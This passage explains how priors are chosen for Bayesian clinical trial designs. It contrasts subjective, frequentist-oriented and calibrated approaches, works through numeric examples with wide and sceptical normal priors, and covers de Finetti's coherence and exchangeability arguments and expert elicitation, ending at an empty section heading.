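# Subjective, Frequentist-Oriented and Calibrated Bayes: How Priors Are Chosen and Why the Labels Are Disputed

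## What is a prior, and what is there to choose?

In Bayesian inference, the analyst assigns probabilities to the possible values of an unknown quantity, such as the effect of a drug, and revises them when data come in. The probability distribution before the data arrive is called the prior distribution, or prior. The rule for revising it goes back to Thomas Bayes, whose eighteenth-century theorem was published after his death, and to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who applied it across the sciences. According to *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025), the rival frequentist school of Ronald Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson dominated the twentieth century, and Bayesian methods revived late in the century, when new algorithms made the calculations feasible.

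Every Bayesian analysis needs a prior, and Bayesians disagree about what makes one good. Some want it to express what a person or a panel of experts believes. Others choose a prior that keeps wrong conclusions rare, or try to match how real effects vary from drug to drug. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) covers trials whose main conclusion rests on a Bayesian analysis, and much of it concerns how to build and justify a prior.

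### A trial with one unknown

Zhou and Ji (2021), in *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs*, use an example simple enough to work by hand. It is a single-arm trial, meaning that every patient receives the drug and there is no comparison group. Patients' outcomes follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an unknown mean θ and, in the version here, a standard deviation of 1. The drug helps if θ is positive, and the trial's purpose is to find out whether it is. Treating the standard deviation as known is a convenience, and Zhou and Ji note that little would change without it. Because the standard deviation is 1, θ = 0.2 means an average improvement of one fifth of the standard deviation between patients.

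The prior, written p(θ), is the distribution the analyst gives to θ before seeing data. The likelihood, p(data | θ), is the probability of the data that the trial actually produced, read as a function of θ. It is high for values of θ that would make such data unsurprising. The posterior, p(θ | data), is the distribution that results from combining prior and likelihood with Bayes' rule:

p(θ | data) = p(data | θ) × p(θ) / p(data)

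The denominator is the same for every θ and only makes the total probability come to 1, so one multiplies the prior by the likelihood at each value of θ and rescales.

For normal outcomes and a normal prior there is a shortcut. Write N(μ, ν²) for a normal prior with mean μ and variance ν², and let n patients have outcomes that average ȳ. The likelihood is proportional to exp(−n(θ − ȳ)²/2), so the individual outcomes drop out and only their number and their average matter. The prior is proportional to exp(−(θ − μ)²/(2ν²)). Multiplying these expressions means adding their exponents. The sum is again a quadratic in θ, so the posterior is again normal, with

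posterior mean = (μ/ν² + n × ȳ) / (1/ν² + n)

posterior variance = 1 / (1/ν² + n)

The formula is easier to read in terms of precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. The prior has precision 1/ν², and each patient adds a precision of 1. The posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and the observed mean, weighted by their precisions. A prior of precision 100 therefore has the same weight as 100 extra patients whose outcomes averaged μ. Statisticians call this number the prior effective sample size, and the FDA lists it as one way to measure a prior's influence.

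### Two priors and one result

Suppose 200 patients enrol and their outcomes average 0.2. One analyst uses the prior N(0, 1) and another uses N(0, 0.1²). Both priors centre on 0, so both analysts start by giving the drug a 50% chance of working, but they differ in how large an effect they consider plausible. The wide N(0, 1) prior puts 95% of its probability between about −2 and 2, while the N(0, 0.1²) prior puts 95% between about −0.2 and 0.2. Statisticians call the narrower prior sceptical because it suits someone who doubts that the effect can be large. The FDA considers it a natural choice where, for instance, several closely related drugs have already failed.

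Taken literally as an opinion, the wide prior is stranger than the sceptical one. It gives nearly a one-in-three chance to an effect, good or bad, bigger than the standard deviation between patients. Few people would expect that of a new drug. People use such priors because they are weak. This one carries only as much information as a single patient, compared with a hundred patients for the sceptical prior.

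With the wide prior, the posterior mean is 200 × 0.2 / (1 + 200) = 40/201, or about 0.199. With the sceptical prior, it is 40 / (100 + 200), or about 0.133. The probability of benefit is the share of the posterior above 0. With the wide prior, the posterior standard deviation is 1/√201, or about 0.071, so 0 is about 2.82 standard deviations below the mean and the probability of benefit is about 0.998. With the sceptical prior, the standard deviation is 1/√300, or about 0.058, so 0 is about 2.31 standard deviations below the mean and the probability is about 0.990.

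So the sceptical analyst reports an effect a third smaller but is still almost certain that there is one. The choice of prior matters more for the size of the effect than for whether it exists. If a drug needed an effect of at least 0.1 to be worth taking, the probability that it meets that threshold would be 0.92 with the wide prior and 0.72 with the sceptical one.

The gap closes as patients are added. Here is the same calculation with the observed mean held at 0.2:

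| Patients | Posterior mean, wide prior | Posterior mean, sceptical prior | Probability of benefit, wide prior | Probability of benefit, sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.196 | 0.067 | 0.919 | 0.793 |
| 200 | 0.199 | 0.133 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.200 | 0.182 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 0.200 | 0.198 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

The usual reassurance about priors is that conclusions become less sensitive to the prior as data accumulate, as Arjas and Gasbarra (2023) note in *Is control of type I error rate needed in Bayesian clinical trial designs?* How much data this takes depends on the prior's precision. The prior N(0, 0.01²) is equivalent to 10,000 imaginary patients with no average benefit, so an analyst who used it would still put the effect at about 0.004 after 200 real patients. Early in a trial, or in a rare disease, there may be too little data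 to reduce the prior's influence much.

### Credible intervals and thresholds

People usually report summaries of a posterior rather than the whole curve. One summary is a credible interval, a range that contains θ with a stated posterior probability. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.061 to 0.337 with the wide prior and from 0.020 to 0.246 with the sceptical one.

To turn a posterior into a decision, the designer sets a threshold for the posterior probability of benefit, and the trial stops and declares success when the probability exceeds it. Zhou and Ji write the rule as Pr(θ > 0 | data) > γ. The FDA's version is Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as beneficial and c is the threshold. A threshold of 0.98 means accepting up to a 2% posterior probability that the drug does not work when the trial declares success. Arjas and Gasbarra instead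 define the threshold as the tolerated probability of a false positive, which here would be 2%.

A success threshold can make a small difference between priors matter. Both analysts declare success if the threshold for the probability of benefit is 0.95. If it is 0.99, only the analyst with the wide prior does, because the sceptical prior gives a probability of 0.9895 before rounding.

### Belief and frequency

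On the belief reading of probability, saying that θ is above 0 with probability 0.998 describes how confident someone with this prior and these data should be. The drug either works or does not, so the probability reflects that person's uncertainty. The statistician David Spiegelhalter illustrates this in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist* by flipping a coin, peeking at it, covering it and asking for the probability of heads. Most people hesitate and then say "50–50", although no randomness is left, only their ignorance.

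Frequentists, by contrast, define a probability as the proportion of times that something happens over a long run of repetitions. "θ is above 0" has no such proportion, because θ stays the same no matter how many times we repeat the trial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) discusses the general difficulty as the problem of the single case. Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, accepted the consequence and held that the "probability of death" of one particular person has no meaning. Sosa and colleagues give another example, a bet on a particular horse in a particular race.

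Both readings have problems. The long run is mostly imaginary, because nobody repeats the same trial in the same population for ever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that no finite set of results constrains what an infinite series would do. The belief reading applies easily to single cases, but the probability then depends on whose belief it is. The two analysts above reached 0.998 and 0.990 from identical data, and neither made a mistake. Coherence, the Bayesian term for consistency among a person's own probabilities, does not tell them which prior to start from.

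Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the belief reading, expressed its central idea as "probability does not exist". Spiegelhalter largely agrees, but adds that it is often useful to act as if it did. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, objects that this "as if" revives an old confusion, since de Finetti denied only that probability is an objective property of the world. If de Finetti is right about this, a prior can be a valid probability distribution even if there is no true distribution for it to match.

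### Error rates

Frequentist quantities describe how a method behaves over imagined repetitions of the same trial, with θ fixed. A rule that declares success after 200 patients if the probability of benefit is above 0.95 requires an observed mean above 0.117 under the wide prior and above 0.142 under the sceptical one.

The type I error rate is the chance of declaring success when the drug has no effect. When θ = 0, the rule declares success in just under 5% of repetitions with the wide prior and in 2.2% with the sceptical prior. Power is the chance of declaring success when the drug has a given effect. When θ = 0.2, power is 88% with the wide prior and 79% with the sceptical prior, so the sceptical prior gives fewer false positives but misses more drugs that work.

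Somebody has to choose the 0.2 in that power calculation, usually from earlier studies or clinical judgement. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, therefore calls it a misconception that frequentist practice is "prior-free". Frequentists also rely on prior judgements in planning, but they do not write them down as a distribution or carry their uncertainty through to the result. That seems right about planning. The two schools still use prior information differently, though, because a frequentist's guess about the effect is used to set the number of patients to enrol and then plays no part in the analysis.

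Coverage is the proportion of repetitions in which an interval contains the true value. A frequentist's 95% confidence interval has 95% coverage by construction, but this describes the procedure and doesn't give the probability that θ lies in the particular interval calculated. In the example, the confidence interval runs from 0.061 to 0.339, almost exactly matching the credible interval from the wide prior. The sceptical prior pulls its 95% credible interval towards 0, so that interval covers the true value in about 98% of repetitions if θ is 0, but in only about 84% if θ is 0.2. To a frequentist, the 84% is a defect. An analyst who really holds the sceptical prior can reply that an effect of 0.2 was improbable, and that the 95% was never meant to hold for each value of θ separately.

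### Prior, threshold and looks

Trials usually include interim analyses, which are planned looks at the data before the end, at which the trial may stop. The trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine, which had a Bayesian design, planned four. Each look gives a useless drug another chance to cross the threshold by luck, so the type I error rate rises with the number of looks. The posterior formula, however, has no term for looks, so 200 patients with a mean of 0.2 lead to the same posterior whether or not anyone checked the data at 50 patients.

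A designer therefore has three things to set before the first patient enrols: the prior, the threshold (or one threshold for each look) and the number and timing of the looks. If the designer uses the wide prior and raises the threshold from 0.95 to 0.978, success at 200 patients requires an observed mean of 0.142, the same as with the sceptical prior and a threshold of 0.95. But if the trial adds a look at 50 patients, early success requires an observed mean of 0.29 with the wide prior and higher threshold, and 0.40 with the sceptical prior and a threshold of 0.95. A sceptical prior is strictest when there are few data, which is why the FDA mentions it as a guard against stopping on an early run of luck.

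Delaying the first analysis can also reduce the prior's influence. Arjas and Gasbarra suggest a compulsory burn-in, with no stopping rule applied until enough patients have been treated, for trials where sensitivity to the prior is a concern. In the example, taking the first look at 200 patients instead of 50 reduces the gap between the two analysts' probabilities of benefit from about 13 percentage points to less than one.

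## Which three approaches are distinguished, and where does the division come from?

The three-way division grew out of a narrow dispute about interim analyses. Frequentists who plan several looks at the data make success harder to declare at each look, to control the overall type I error rate. Statisticians disagreed about whether Bayesians have to do the same. FDA guidance from 2010 and 2019 favoured such adjustments, while the Bayesian statistician Donald Berry had argued in the 1980s that they were unnecessary. Zhou and Ji took up the question in a 2021 preprint, published as a journal article in 2023, and found that the two sides meant different things by whether a design "needs" adjusting.

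Zhou and Ji sorted Bayesian designs by what the designer is trying to achieve, because that goal determines whether interim analyses require a change to the design. For example, with the wide prior N(0, 1), a threshold of 0.95 and a trial of up to 1,000 patients, a drug with no effect is declared a success 5% of the time with a single final analysis and 13% of the time with five equally spaced ones. A designer who has promised a rate of 5% must therefore change something when there are five analyses, but one who only wants the right posterior need not, since analyzing the data early does not affect it.

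### The three perspectives

A frequentist-oriented designer chooses the prior and the thresholds to give the design good frequentist properties, especially a type I error rate below an agreed limit. The designer therefore needs a more sceptical prior or higher thresholds when there are more looks at the data.

A subjective Bayesian designer chooses a prior that expresses someone's beliefs about the drug, and thresholds that express how much risk that person will accept. Someone who considers a false success 19 times as bad as missing a drug that works should use a threshold of 19/20, or 0.95. Extra looks at the data change neither the beliefs nor the attitude to risk, so under this simple way of counting losses the design needs no adjustment. Zhou and Ji show that if the designer also counts the cost of enrolling each patient, a look planned for later can affect whether it is best to stop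 now.

A calibrated Bayesian designer thinks about a long series of trials whose true effects vary, and wants good operating characteristics across that series. Zhou and Ji propose two measures. The false discovery rate is the share of declared successes in which the drug does not work, and the false positive rate is the share of trials of ineffective drugs that end in a declared success. The designer simulates many trials under a range of plausible population distributions and checks both rates. Whether extra looks require an adjustment depends on the prior. If the prior matches the population distribution and the model for patients' outcomes is right, a threshold of 0.95 keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5% with any number of looks. If the prior is too wide, extra looks raise the rate. The idea comes from the statisticians Donald Rubin and Roderick Little. Rubin called a procedure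 calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events actually happen.

| Perspective | Aim of the prior and thresholds | Adjust for looks? | Settings that suit it, in Zhou and Ji's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequentist-oriented | Good frequentist properties, such as a low type I error rate | Yes | Large confirmatory trials |
| Subjective | To express beliefs and personal tolerance of risk | No | Trials for rare diseases, small trials in children |
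| Calibrated | Good operating characteristics in plausible scenarios | Sometimes | Animal studies for drug screening, early trials such as dose finding |

The last column reflects practical constraints more than statistical theory. The frequentist-oriented approach suits confirmatory trials mainly because regulators require control of the type I error rate there, or did when Zhou and Ji wrote, before the FDA's 2026 draft guidance. The alternatives also have problems in such trials. Too many people have a stake in the decision for anyone to write down one set of beliefs and losses. A prior based on past trials would favour drugs like pembrolizumab, a cancer drug with a high success rate in solid tumours, and might encourage companies to concentrate on areas with past successes. In a rare disease, by contrast, a designer can interview the few experts and agree on a simple loss function. In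 early research, the sponsor can often decide how strictly to control type I error.

Zhou and Ji regard the subjective approach as ideal in principle, but rely on frequentist-type measures to explain a design and to see how its prior, losses and thresholds work in practice. They also want designers of both exploratory and confirmatory trials to examine operating characteristics in plausible scenarios, alongside the usual frequentist properties. Their recommended practice therefore draws on all three classes, which suggests that the classes are not really rival schools.

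### Objections to the labels

Arjas and Gasbarra, in the July 2026 version of their paper, follow this division but criticise each part of it. They rename the subjective class "the Bayesian perspective" because, they argue, people often take "subjective" to mean unscientific or even arbitrary, which makes frequentist methods look objective by comparison. They add that several experts assess a trial's prior before anyone may use it, so "inter-subjective" would be a better description. They question whether the frequentist-oriented approach is Bayesian at all, because parts of it conflict with Bayesian foundations. They also ask why, in the calibrated approach, someone who knew the population distribution would not use it as the prior, which would make the mathematics the same as in the ordinary Bayesian approach.

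The first of these changes only renames a class and would not move any design from one class to another. But the new name is slanted, because calling ordinary Bayesian inference "the Bayesian perspective" makes the other two classes look like departures that need justifying. The objections to those two classes go further, since anyone who fully accepted both objections would be left with one kind of Bayesian design.

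Some Bayesians are comfortable with the word "subjective". Spiegelhalter (2004), in *Incorporating Bayesian Ideas into Health-Care Evaluation*, lists the acknowledgement of subjectivity among the attractions of the approach. A drug company, a regulator and a patient can reasonably start from different opinions, and a Bayesian analysis makes clear whose opinion is being used. Kass (2006), in *Kinds of Bayesians*, objects instead to the word "objective" and suggests replacing "objective Bayesian" with "reference Bayesian" or "pragmatic Bayesian".

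### Earlier classifications

In *46656 Varieties of Bayesians*, I. J. Good (1971) had already complained that people who attack or defend the Bayesian position assume there is only one. His letter to *The American Statistician* lists eleven points on which Bayesians can differ. Four of them have two options, six have three and one has four, which gives 2⁴ × 3⁶ × 4 = 46,656 combinations. Good noted that this was more than the number of professional statisticians, so some categories must be empty.

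Good distinguishes Bayesians by their views on physical probability, the kind that would exist in the world whatever anyone thought, and on intuitive probability. A Bayesian may assume that physical probabilities exist, deny it, or use them without commitment. For intuitive probability, a Bayesian may treat personal probabilities as primary, treat logical ones as primary, or take one of two intermediate positions. This gives twelve combinations of views on the meaning of probability, before anyone has chosen a prior.

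Good's definition of a Bayesian excluded von Mises, who accepted Bayes' theorem only where the prior was itself a physical distribution based on a large sample. If von Mises were counted, Good wrote, there would be at least 46,657 varieties. The population distribution in Zhou and Ji's calibrated approach resembles the kind of prior that von Mises would have accepted. A calibrated Bayesian is less strict, though, because the prior only has to perform well for a range of plausible population distributions, and none of these has to be measured from a large sample.

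Commenting on articles by James Berger and Michael Goldstein, who had defended opposing versions of Bayesian statistics, Kass thought the two would very likely reach similar conclusions from the same data. He preferred questions to categories, so he drew up nine to find out where they differed. One, which he called especially consequential, was whether Bayesian inferences need good frequentist operating characteristics, because the answer determines whether anyone checks for them. Another was whether the Bayesian paradigm does more than supply candidate procedures for frequentists to judge. For Kass, answering yes to this made someone a Bayesian.

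Kass's test counts some members of the frequentist-oriented class as Bayesians but not others. A designer passes if they raise the threshold to satisfy a regulator but still use the posterior to tell doctors how large the benefit probably is, because they get more from the Bayesian calculation than a candidate procedure. Someone who has no use for the posterior once the trial has met its error rate fails. Arjas and Gasbarra's doubt about the whole class therefore seems too broad, at least if one accepts Kass's idea of what makes a Bayesian.

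Health researchers have also ranked Bayesian methods by purity. Empirical Bayes, the least pure, estimates the prior from many experiments and reports results in frequentist terms. Reference Bayes uses a prior meant to be neutral. "Proper" Bayes uses a prior based on evidence about the quantity, and decision-theoretic Bayes adds explicit gains and losses. Zhou and Ji's subjective class combines the last two, and their calibrated class has something in common with empirical Bayes. But Zhou and Ji have no class for neutral priors, although five of Kass's nine questions concern default or "objective" inference. People use the wide prior N(0, 1) because it is weak, and none of the three labels describes a prior chosen for that reason.

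Spiegelhalter classifies priors instead of statisticians. He borrows the phrase "community of priors" for the range of starting points that people should consider when they interpret a trial. Members of the community include:

- clinical priors, which represent expert opinion
- evidence-based priors, which summarise earlier studies
- reference priors, which serve as a neutral baseline
- sceptical priors, which express doubt about large effects
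- enthusiastic priors, which express optimism

On this view, one trial can use several priors. For example, Arjas and Gasbarra suggest that regulators approve a sceptical prior for deciding that a drug works, while the sponsor picks a more optimistic one for deciding that the trial is futile.

### Three questions inside the labels

The older classifications help to separate three questions that the labels conflate: what a probability means, where the prior comes from, and what standard the design must meet. The three approaches deal with them roughly as follows.

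| | Subjective | Frequentist-oriented | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of probability | Degree of belief | Left open | Left open |
| Source of the prior | Expert opinion, earlier evidence | Anything that gives the required error rates | Effects found in comparable trials |
| Standard for the design | Agreement with the person's beliefs and tolerance of risk | Type I error rate and power | False discovery rate, false positive rate and coverage over a series of trials |

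Kass argues that an interest in error rates does not commit a statistician to the frequency reading of probability, although people often assume it does. This is why the "left open" entries matter. He credits Good with observing in 1959 that one can reasonably interpret probability as belief while carrying out frequentist calculations. Kass also sees no basic inconsistency in defining probability by long-run frequency and still giving subjective Bayesian inference an important role. He concludes that people can decide what to think of Bayesian inference without first settling the meaning of probability.

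Kass's answers show how freely the three can vary. He thinks belief is the proper foundation for inference, but he accepts default priors in scientific work because he would hesitate to report a posterior probability unless the data dominated every relevant prior. In the running example, the two priors still gave noticeably different results after 50 patients, so he would presumably wait for more data. He also uses coverage, a frequentist standard, to choose among rules for making default priors. So he is subjective on the meaning of probability and leans towards the frequentists on standards, while his priors come from a source that Zhou and Ji's scheme leaves out.

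Even within a single label, a design can look well calibrated by one standard and badly calibrated by another. Zhou and Ji simulated trials of up to 1,000 patients with five looks at the data, a threshold of 0.95 and the sceptical prior N(0, 0.1²), when true effects had a standard deviation of 0.5. The false discovery rate was only 0.3%, but the 95% credible intervals contained the true effect just 60.5% of the time, because the prior pulled large effects too far towards zero.

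### One prior, three labels

A hypothetical trial checks its data after every 200 patients, up to 1,000, and declares success if the probability of benefit exceeds 0.95. Its prior is N(0, 0.054²), which is more sceptical than either of the priors used so far and has the same weight as 343 imaginary patients with no average benefit. If the first 200 patients' outcomes average 0.2, the posterior mean is 0.074 and the probability of benefit is about 0.957, so the trial narrowly meets the criterion for stopping at the first look. Three designers could choose this prior for different reasons.

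One of them wants to express doubt. Spiegelhalter describes a rule for this, which centres the prior on zero and gives a small probability, say 5%, to an effect at least as large as the one the trial was designed to detect. A trial with 1,000 patients and a single analysis at the 5% level has nearly 90% power to detect an effect of 0.09, so the rule gives a standard deviation of 0.09/1.645, or about 0.055. Expert interviews are not precise enough to distinguish this from 0.054.

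Another designer has no opinion about the drug and wants a type I error rate of 5% with five looks. Zhou and Ji calculate that a N(0, 0.054²) prior gives this rate. A third designer has studied earlier trials of comparable drugs and estimates that their true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.054. If that estimate is right, no more than 5% of declared successes will be false, and 95% of the 95% credible intervals will contain the true effect.

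All three designers will report the same posterior and make the same decision at every look. The first design is subjective, the second frequentist-oriented and the third calibrated because of their origins, but nobody could tell which was which from the prior, the threshold or the data.

The three designers respond differently when circumstances change. If the trial's organisers decide to look at the data ten times instead of five, the designer who tuned the type I error rate must narrow the prior or raise the threshold, while the other two can leave their designs alone. If a closely related drug turns out to work, the sceptic has reason to be more hopeful, and the designer with the earlier trials has a new result to add. The designer who wanted a 5% error rate has no reason to change the prior, and making it more optimistic would push the error rate above 5%.

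In practice, designers also have mixed motives. Spiegelhalter notes that people have proposed sceptical priors both as a reasonable expression of doubt and as a way to avoid stopping early on lucky results. He also quotes the view that such a prior need not match any actual person's beliefs. Arjas and Gasbarra repeat his description when they recommend a sceptical prior for regulators, although they object to changing a prior just to meet a frequentist target. These positions are consistent because their regulators have no fixed error rate to meet, but they too recommend a prior partly for what it will prevent.

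## How does a subjective Bayesian choose a prior?

A subjective Bayesian chooses a prior by working out what someone believes about the drug and writing it down as a probability distribution. The theory requires a person's beliefs to be consistent with each other but hardly restricts what those beliefs are, so most of the practical work is questioning experts.

### Probability as a betting price

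Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, defined probability as degree of belief in "Truth and Probability", an essay presented in 1926 and published in 1931, after his death. According to Galavotti's *The notion of subjective probability*, only the French mathematician Émile Borel had done so earlier, in a 1924 review of a book by John Maynard Keynes. De Finetti arrived at a similar definition independently and lectured on it in Paris in 1935.

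De Finetti measured belief by betting. A doctor's degree of belief that a drug works, for example, is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the drug works. If that price is 60 cents, her probability is 0.6.

Now suppose that she also values a ticket that pays $1 if the drug does not work, and that her price for it is 50 cents. A bookmaker sells her both tickets at her own prices:

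| | Drug works | Drug does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on "works", bought for $0.60 | gains $0.40 | loses $0.60 |
| Ticket on "does not work", bought for $0.50 | loses $0.50 | gains $0.50 |
| Total | loses $0.10 | loses $0.10 |

She has paid $1.10 for two tickets that together are certain to return $1. If her two prices had added up to 90 cents, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from her instead, and she would have owed $1 after taking in 90 cents. She avoids a certain loss only if her prices add up to exactly $1.

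A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and de Finetti called degrees of belief coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. Anyone whose betting prices break the rules of probability is open to one. Lehman and Kemeny each proved the converse in 1955, that prices which obey the rules are safe from any finite set of such bets (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dutch Book Arguments*). A similar argument, with bets placed at different times, supports Bayes' rule as the way to revise beliefs. If the doctor plans to revise her prices in some other way when the results come in, a bookmaker who knows her plan can make a certain profit from it.

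The argument has weak points. A person can decline to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Alan Hájek's "Czech Book" argument that the same inconsistent prices that expose the doctor to a sure loss would give her a sure gain if somebody took the other side of the bets. So the prospect of losing money cannot be the whole reason for being coherent. Ramsey and de Finetti both thought of incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, and of the lost money as a symptom of it. The doctor in the table, for example, values the same certain dollar at $1.10 as two tickets and at $1 as a banknote.

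The American statistician Leonard Savage started from choices rather than bets. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) he laid down rules for a person's preferences among courses of action. For example, if a company would run a trial knowing that a rival's drug will fail, and would also run it knowing that the drug will succeed, it should run the trial without waiting to find out. Savage proved that anyone who obeys all his rules acts as if they had one set of probabilities for events and one scale of value for outcomes, and always picked the action with the highest expected value.

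Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, objects that both routes depend on a link between beliefs and preferences, and that preferences do not clearly belong in a theory of reasonable belief. The objection is serious for someone who wants a theory of pure belief, but it matters less for a clinical trial, where people stake money and patients' health on their probabilities.

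### What coherence leaves open

Coherence rules out some combinations of beliefs. Nobody can coherently give a 30% chance to an effect above 0.2 and only a 20% chance to an effect above 0.1, because every effect above 0.2 is also above 0.1. But any single probability distribution for θ is coherent, so coherence allows both the wide prior N(0, 1) and the sceptical prior N(0, 0.1²).

The prior N(5, 0.01²) is also coherent. Someone who holds it is nearly certain that the drug improves outcomes by five times the standard deviation between patients. It is as narrow as the N(0, 0.01²) prior discussed earlier, so the results of 200 real patients would hardly change it. No bookmaker could make a Dutch book against this person, although a bookmaker who knew more about drugs would expect to win money from them.

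Some Bayesians want a formal rule that would narrow the choice of prior, and a later section covers their dispute with the subjectivists. De Finetti instead offered an account of where priors come from.

### De Finetti's theorem

Suppose each patient either responds to a drug or does not. A doctor may judge that the order of the results carries no information, so that "response, response, no response" is as probable as "no response, response, response". If she judges every reordering of a sequence to be as probable as the original, the outcomes are exchangeable for her.

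Exchangeability is weaker than independence. If the doctor treated the outcomes as independent, with a fixed probability of response for each patient, she would learn nothing about the next patient from the results of 100 others. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, stress that the outcomes depend on one another in her assessment because each gives her information about the others. The patients need not affect one another physically.

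De Finetti proved that if a person regards an endless sequence of yes/no outcomes as exchangeable, there is exactly one distribution π over the numbers between 0 and 1 for which

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dπ(θ)

where s is the number of responses among the n patients. The right-hand side is what one would get by drawing a response rate θ from the prior π and then letting each patient respond independently with probability θ. He also proved that the person must be certain that the proportion of responders will settle down to some limit as patients accumulate. The prior is the person's distribution for that limit. As Sosa and colleagues put it, the prior encodes beliefs about a limiting frequency, which is how a theory of pure belief makes contact with the frequencies that other statisticians start from. De Finetti's original proof covered only yes/no outcomes, as *Exchangeability, Conformal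 Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) notes, and later versions extend to other kinds of data.

A doctor with a uniform prior illustrates the theorem. She considers all response rates θ equally plausible, so she gives the first patient a probability of 1/2 of responding. Her probability that the first two patients both respond is ∫₀¹θ²dθ = 1/3, whereas it would be 1/4 if the responses were independent. If the first patient responds, her probability that the second will respond rises to (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3.

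One can also work backwards from predictions to the prior, without mentioning θ. Another doctor might also give the first patient a probability of 1/2 of responding, but raise it only to 0.6 for the second patient if the first responds. If her prior belongs to the beta family, a flexible set of curves for proportions, it must be Beta(2, 2), which has the weight of four imaginary patients, two of them responders.

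This doesn't settle which prior to use, because both doctors are coherent and regard the patients as exchangeable, yet they learn at different speeds. Arjas and Gasbarra cite the theorem as a guarantee that a prior exists, given only infinite exchangeability under an assumed probability. That is correct, but the assumed probability already covers every possible sequence of results, and assigning all those probabilities is the hard part. The theorem also doesn't require that anyone drew the true response rate from the prior. In Fortini and Petrone's example of an urn with an unknown mixture of balls, the mathematics is the same as if somebody had picked the mixture at random, but nobody did, and the prior describes only what the person drawing the balls knows.

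The word "endless" in the statement also matters. Suppose a clinic gives one active pill and one dummy to two patients at random, and the active pill always works and the dummy never does. Exactly one patient will respond, and each is equally likely to be the one, so the two outcomes are exchangeable. But no prior on θ can reproduce this, because two responses have zero probability only if θ = 0, and two failures have zero probability only if θ = 1.

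Exchangeability, the judgment that the order of the results is irrelevant, is also a prior opinion, and sometimes a bad one. If the first 100 patients all responded and the next 100 all failed to, most people would suspect that something had changed, perhaps the manufacturing or the kind of patient enrolled. The doctor with the uniform prior and a firm belief in exchangeability would look only at the total, 100 out of 200, and give patient 201 a one-half probability of responding.

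The outcomes in the running example are numbers rather than yes or no, so the general theorem gives a prior over all possible distributions of outcomes. To get a prior on the single number θ, the designer must also judge that outcomes follow a normal curve with a known standard deviation.

### Asking experts

Elicitation is the process of turning someone's knowledge into a prior. Usually a statistician facilitates and one or more doctors supply the knowledge.

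The facilitator has to begin with quantities that the doctors understand. Nobody has ever met a θ, but doctors do remember patients. Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for trials in rare diseases, suggest asking how many out of 20 patients on standard care typically have the outcome in question. They then put four questions to each expert:

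1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

Statisticians used a similar indirect method in a trial of pyrimethamine, a drug for preventing the brain infection toxoplasmosis in people with AIDS. *The Role of Expert Judgment in Statistical Inference and Evidence-Based Decision-Making* describes how they asked five experts to estimate the probability of infection or death within two years on placebo. Each expert then drew a distribution for the same probability on the drug, assuming the placebo estimate was right. The statisticians converted the drawings into priors for their model's parameter, a ratio of risks that few doctors could have estimated directly.

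The next step is to fit a distribution to the expert's judgments. Suppose that an expert in the running example gives the effect a median of 0.1 and quartiles of 0 and 0.2, so she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that it is below 0 and a one-in-four chance that it is above 0.2. The quartiles of a normal distribution lie 0.674 standard deviations from its mean, so her standard deviation is 0.1/0.674, or about 0.148, and her prior is N(0.1, 0.148²). This prior carries as much information as data from about 45 patients.

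Two numbers are enough to fix a normal curve, but a careful facilitator asks for more. Suppose the expert also gives a one-in-twenty chance to an effect above 0.45. The curve just fitted puts the one-in-twenty point at 0.34, so no normal distribution matches all her answers exactly. The facilitator would usually choose the curve closest to all the answers by minimising the squared differences. Here that is about N(0.108, 0.193²), which carries the weight of only 27 patients. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, favour asking more questions than the curve requires, because people's answers are imprecise and a compromise among several probably represents the expert better.

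The facilitator then shows the expert what the fitted curve implies. In this case it gives a 29% chance that the drug doesn't work, whereas she had said 25%. If she isn't content with that, she can change an answer or the facilitator can try a lopsided curve, and they repeat this until she accepts the result.

Real elicitations follow much the same steps. *Elicitation of expert prior opinion to design the BARJDM trial* describes one for a drug to treat juvenile dermatomyositis, a rare inflammatory disease of children's skin and muscles. The experts heard a talk on Bayesian reasoning and practised by guessing the proportion of black blocks in a jar of 60 pink and black ones. Each then filled in a questionnaire alone and went through the answers privately with a statistician, who displayed the resulting curves on a computer and helped the expert adjust them. *Bayesian prior elicitation on the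 efficacy of medical therapies* describes a London workshop on Crohn's disease in November 2024 that followed the same pattern for placebo and seven treatments, except that the experts completed their questionnaires beforehand. The next section covers how a group should combine its priors into one.

Suppose a small trial enrols 20 patients and their outcomes average 0.2. The expert's first curve gives a probability of benefit of 0.85, and her revised curve gives 0.84. The wide prior gives 0.81 and the sceptical prior 0.64. Refining the expert's curve hardly changes the probability here, but switching to the sceptical prior lowers it substantially.

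The case for elicitation is strongest in small trials. Jiang and colleagues cite a trial in children with polyarteritis nodosa, a rare inflammation of the arteries. A conventional design needed 513 patients for 90% power, but the investigators expected to recruit 40.

### How well elicitation works

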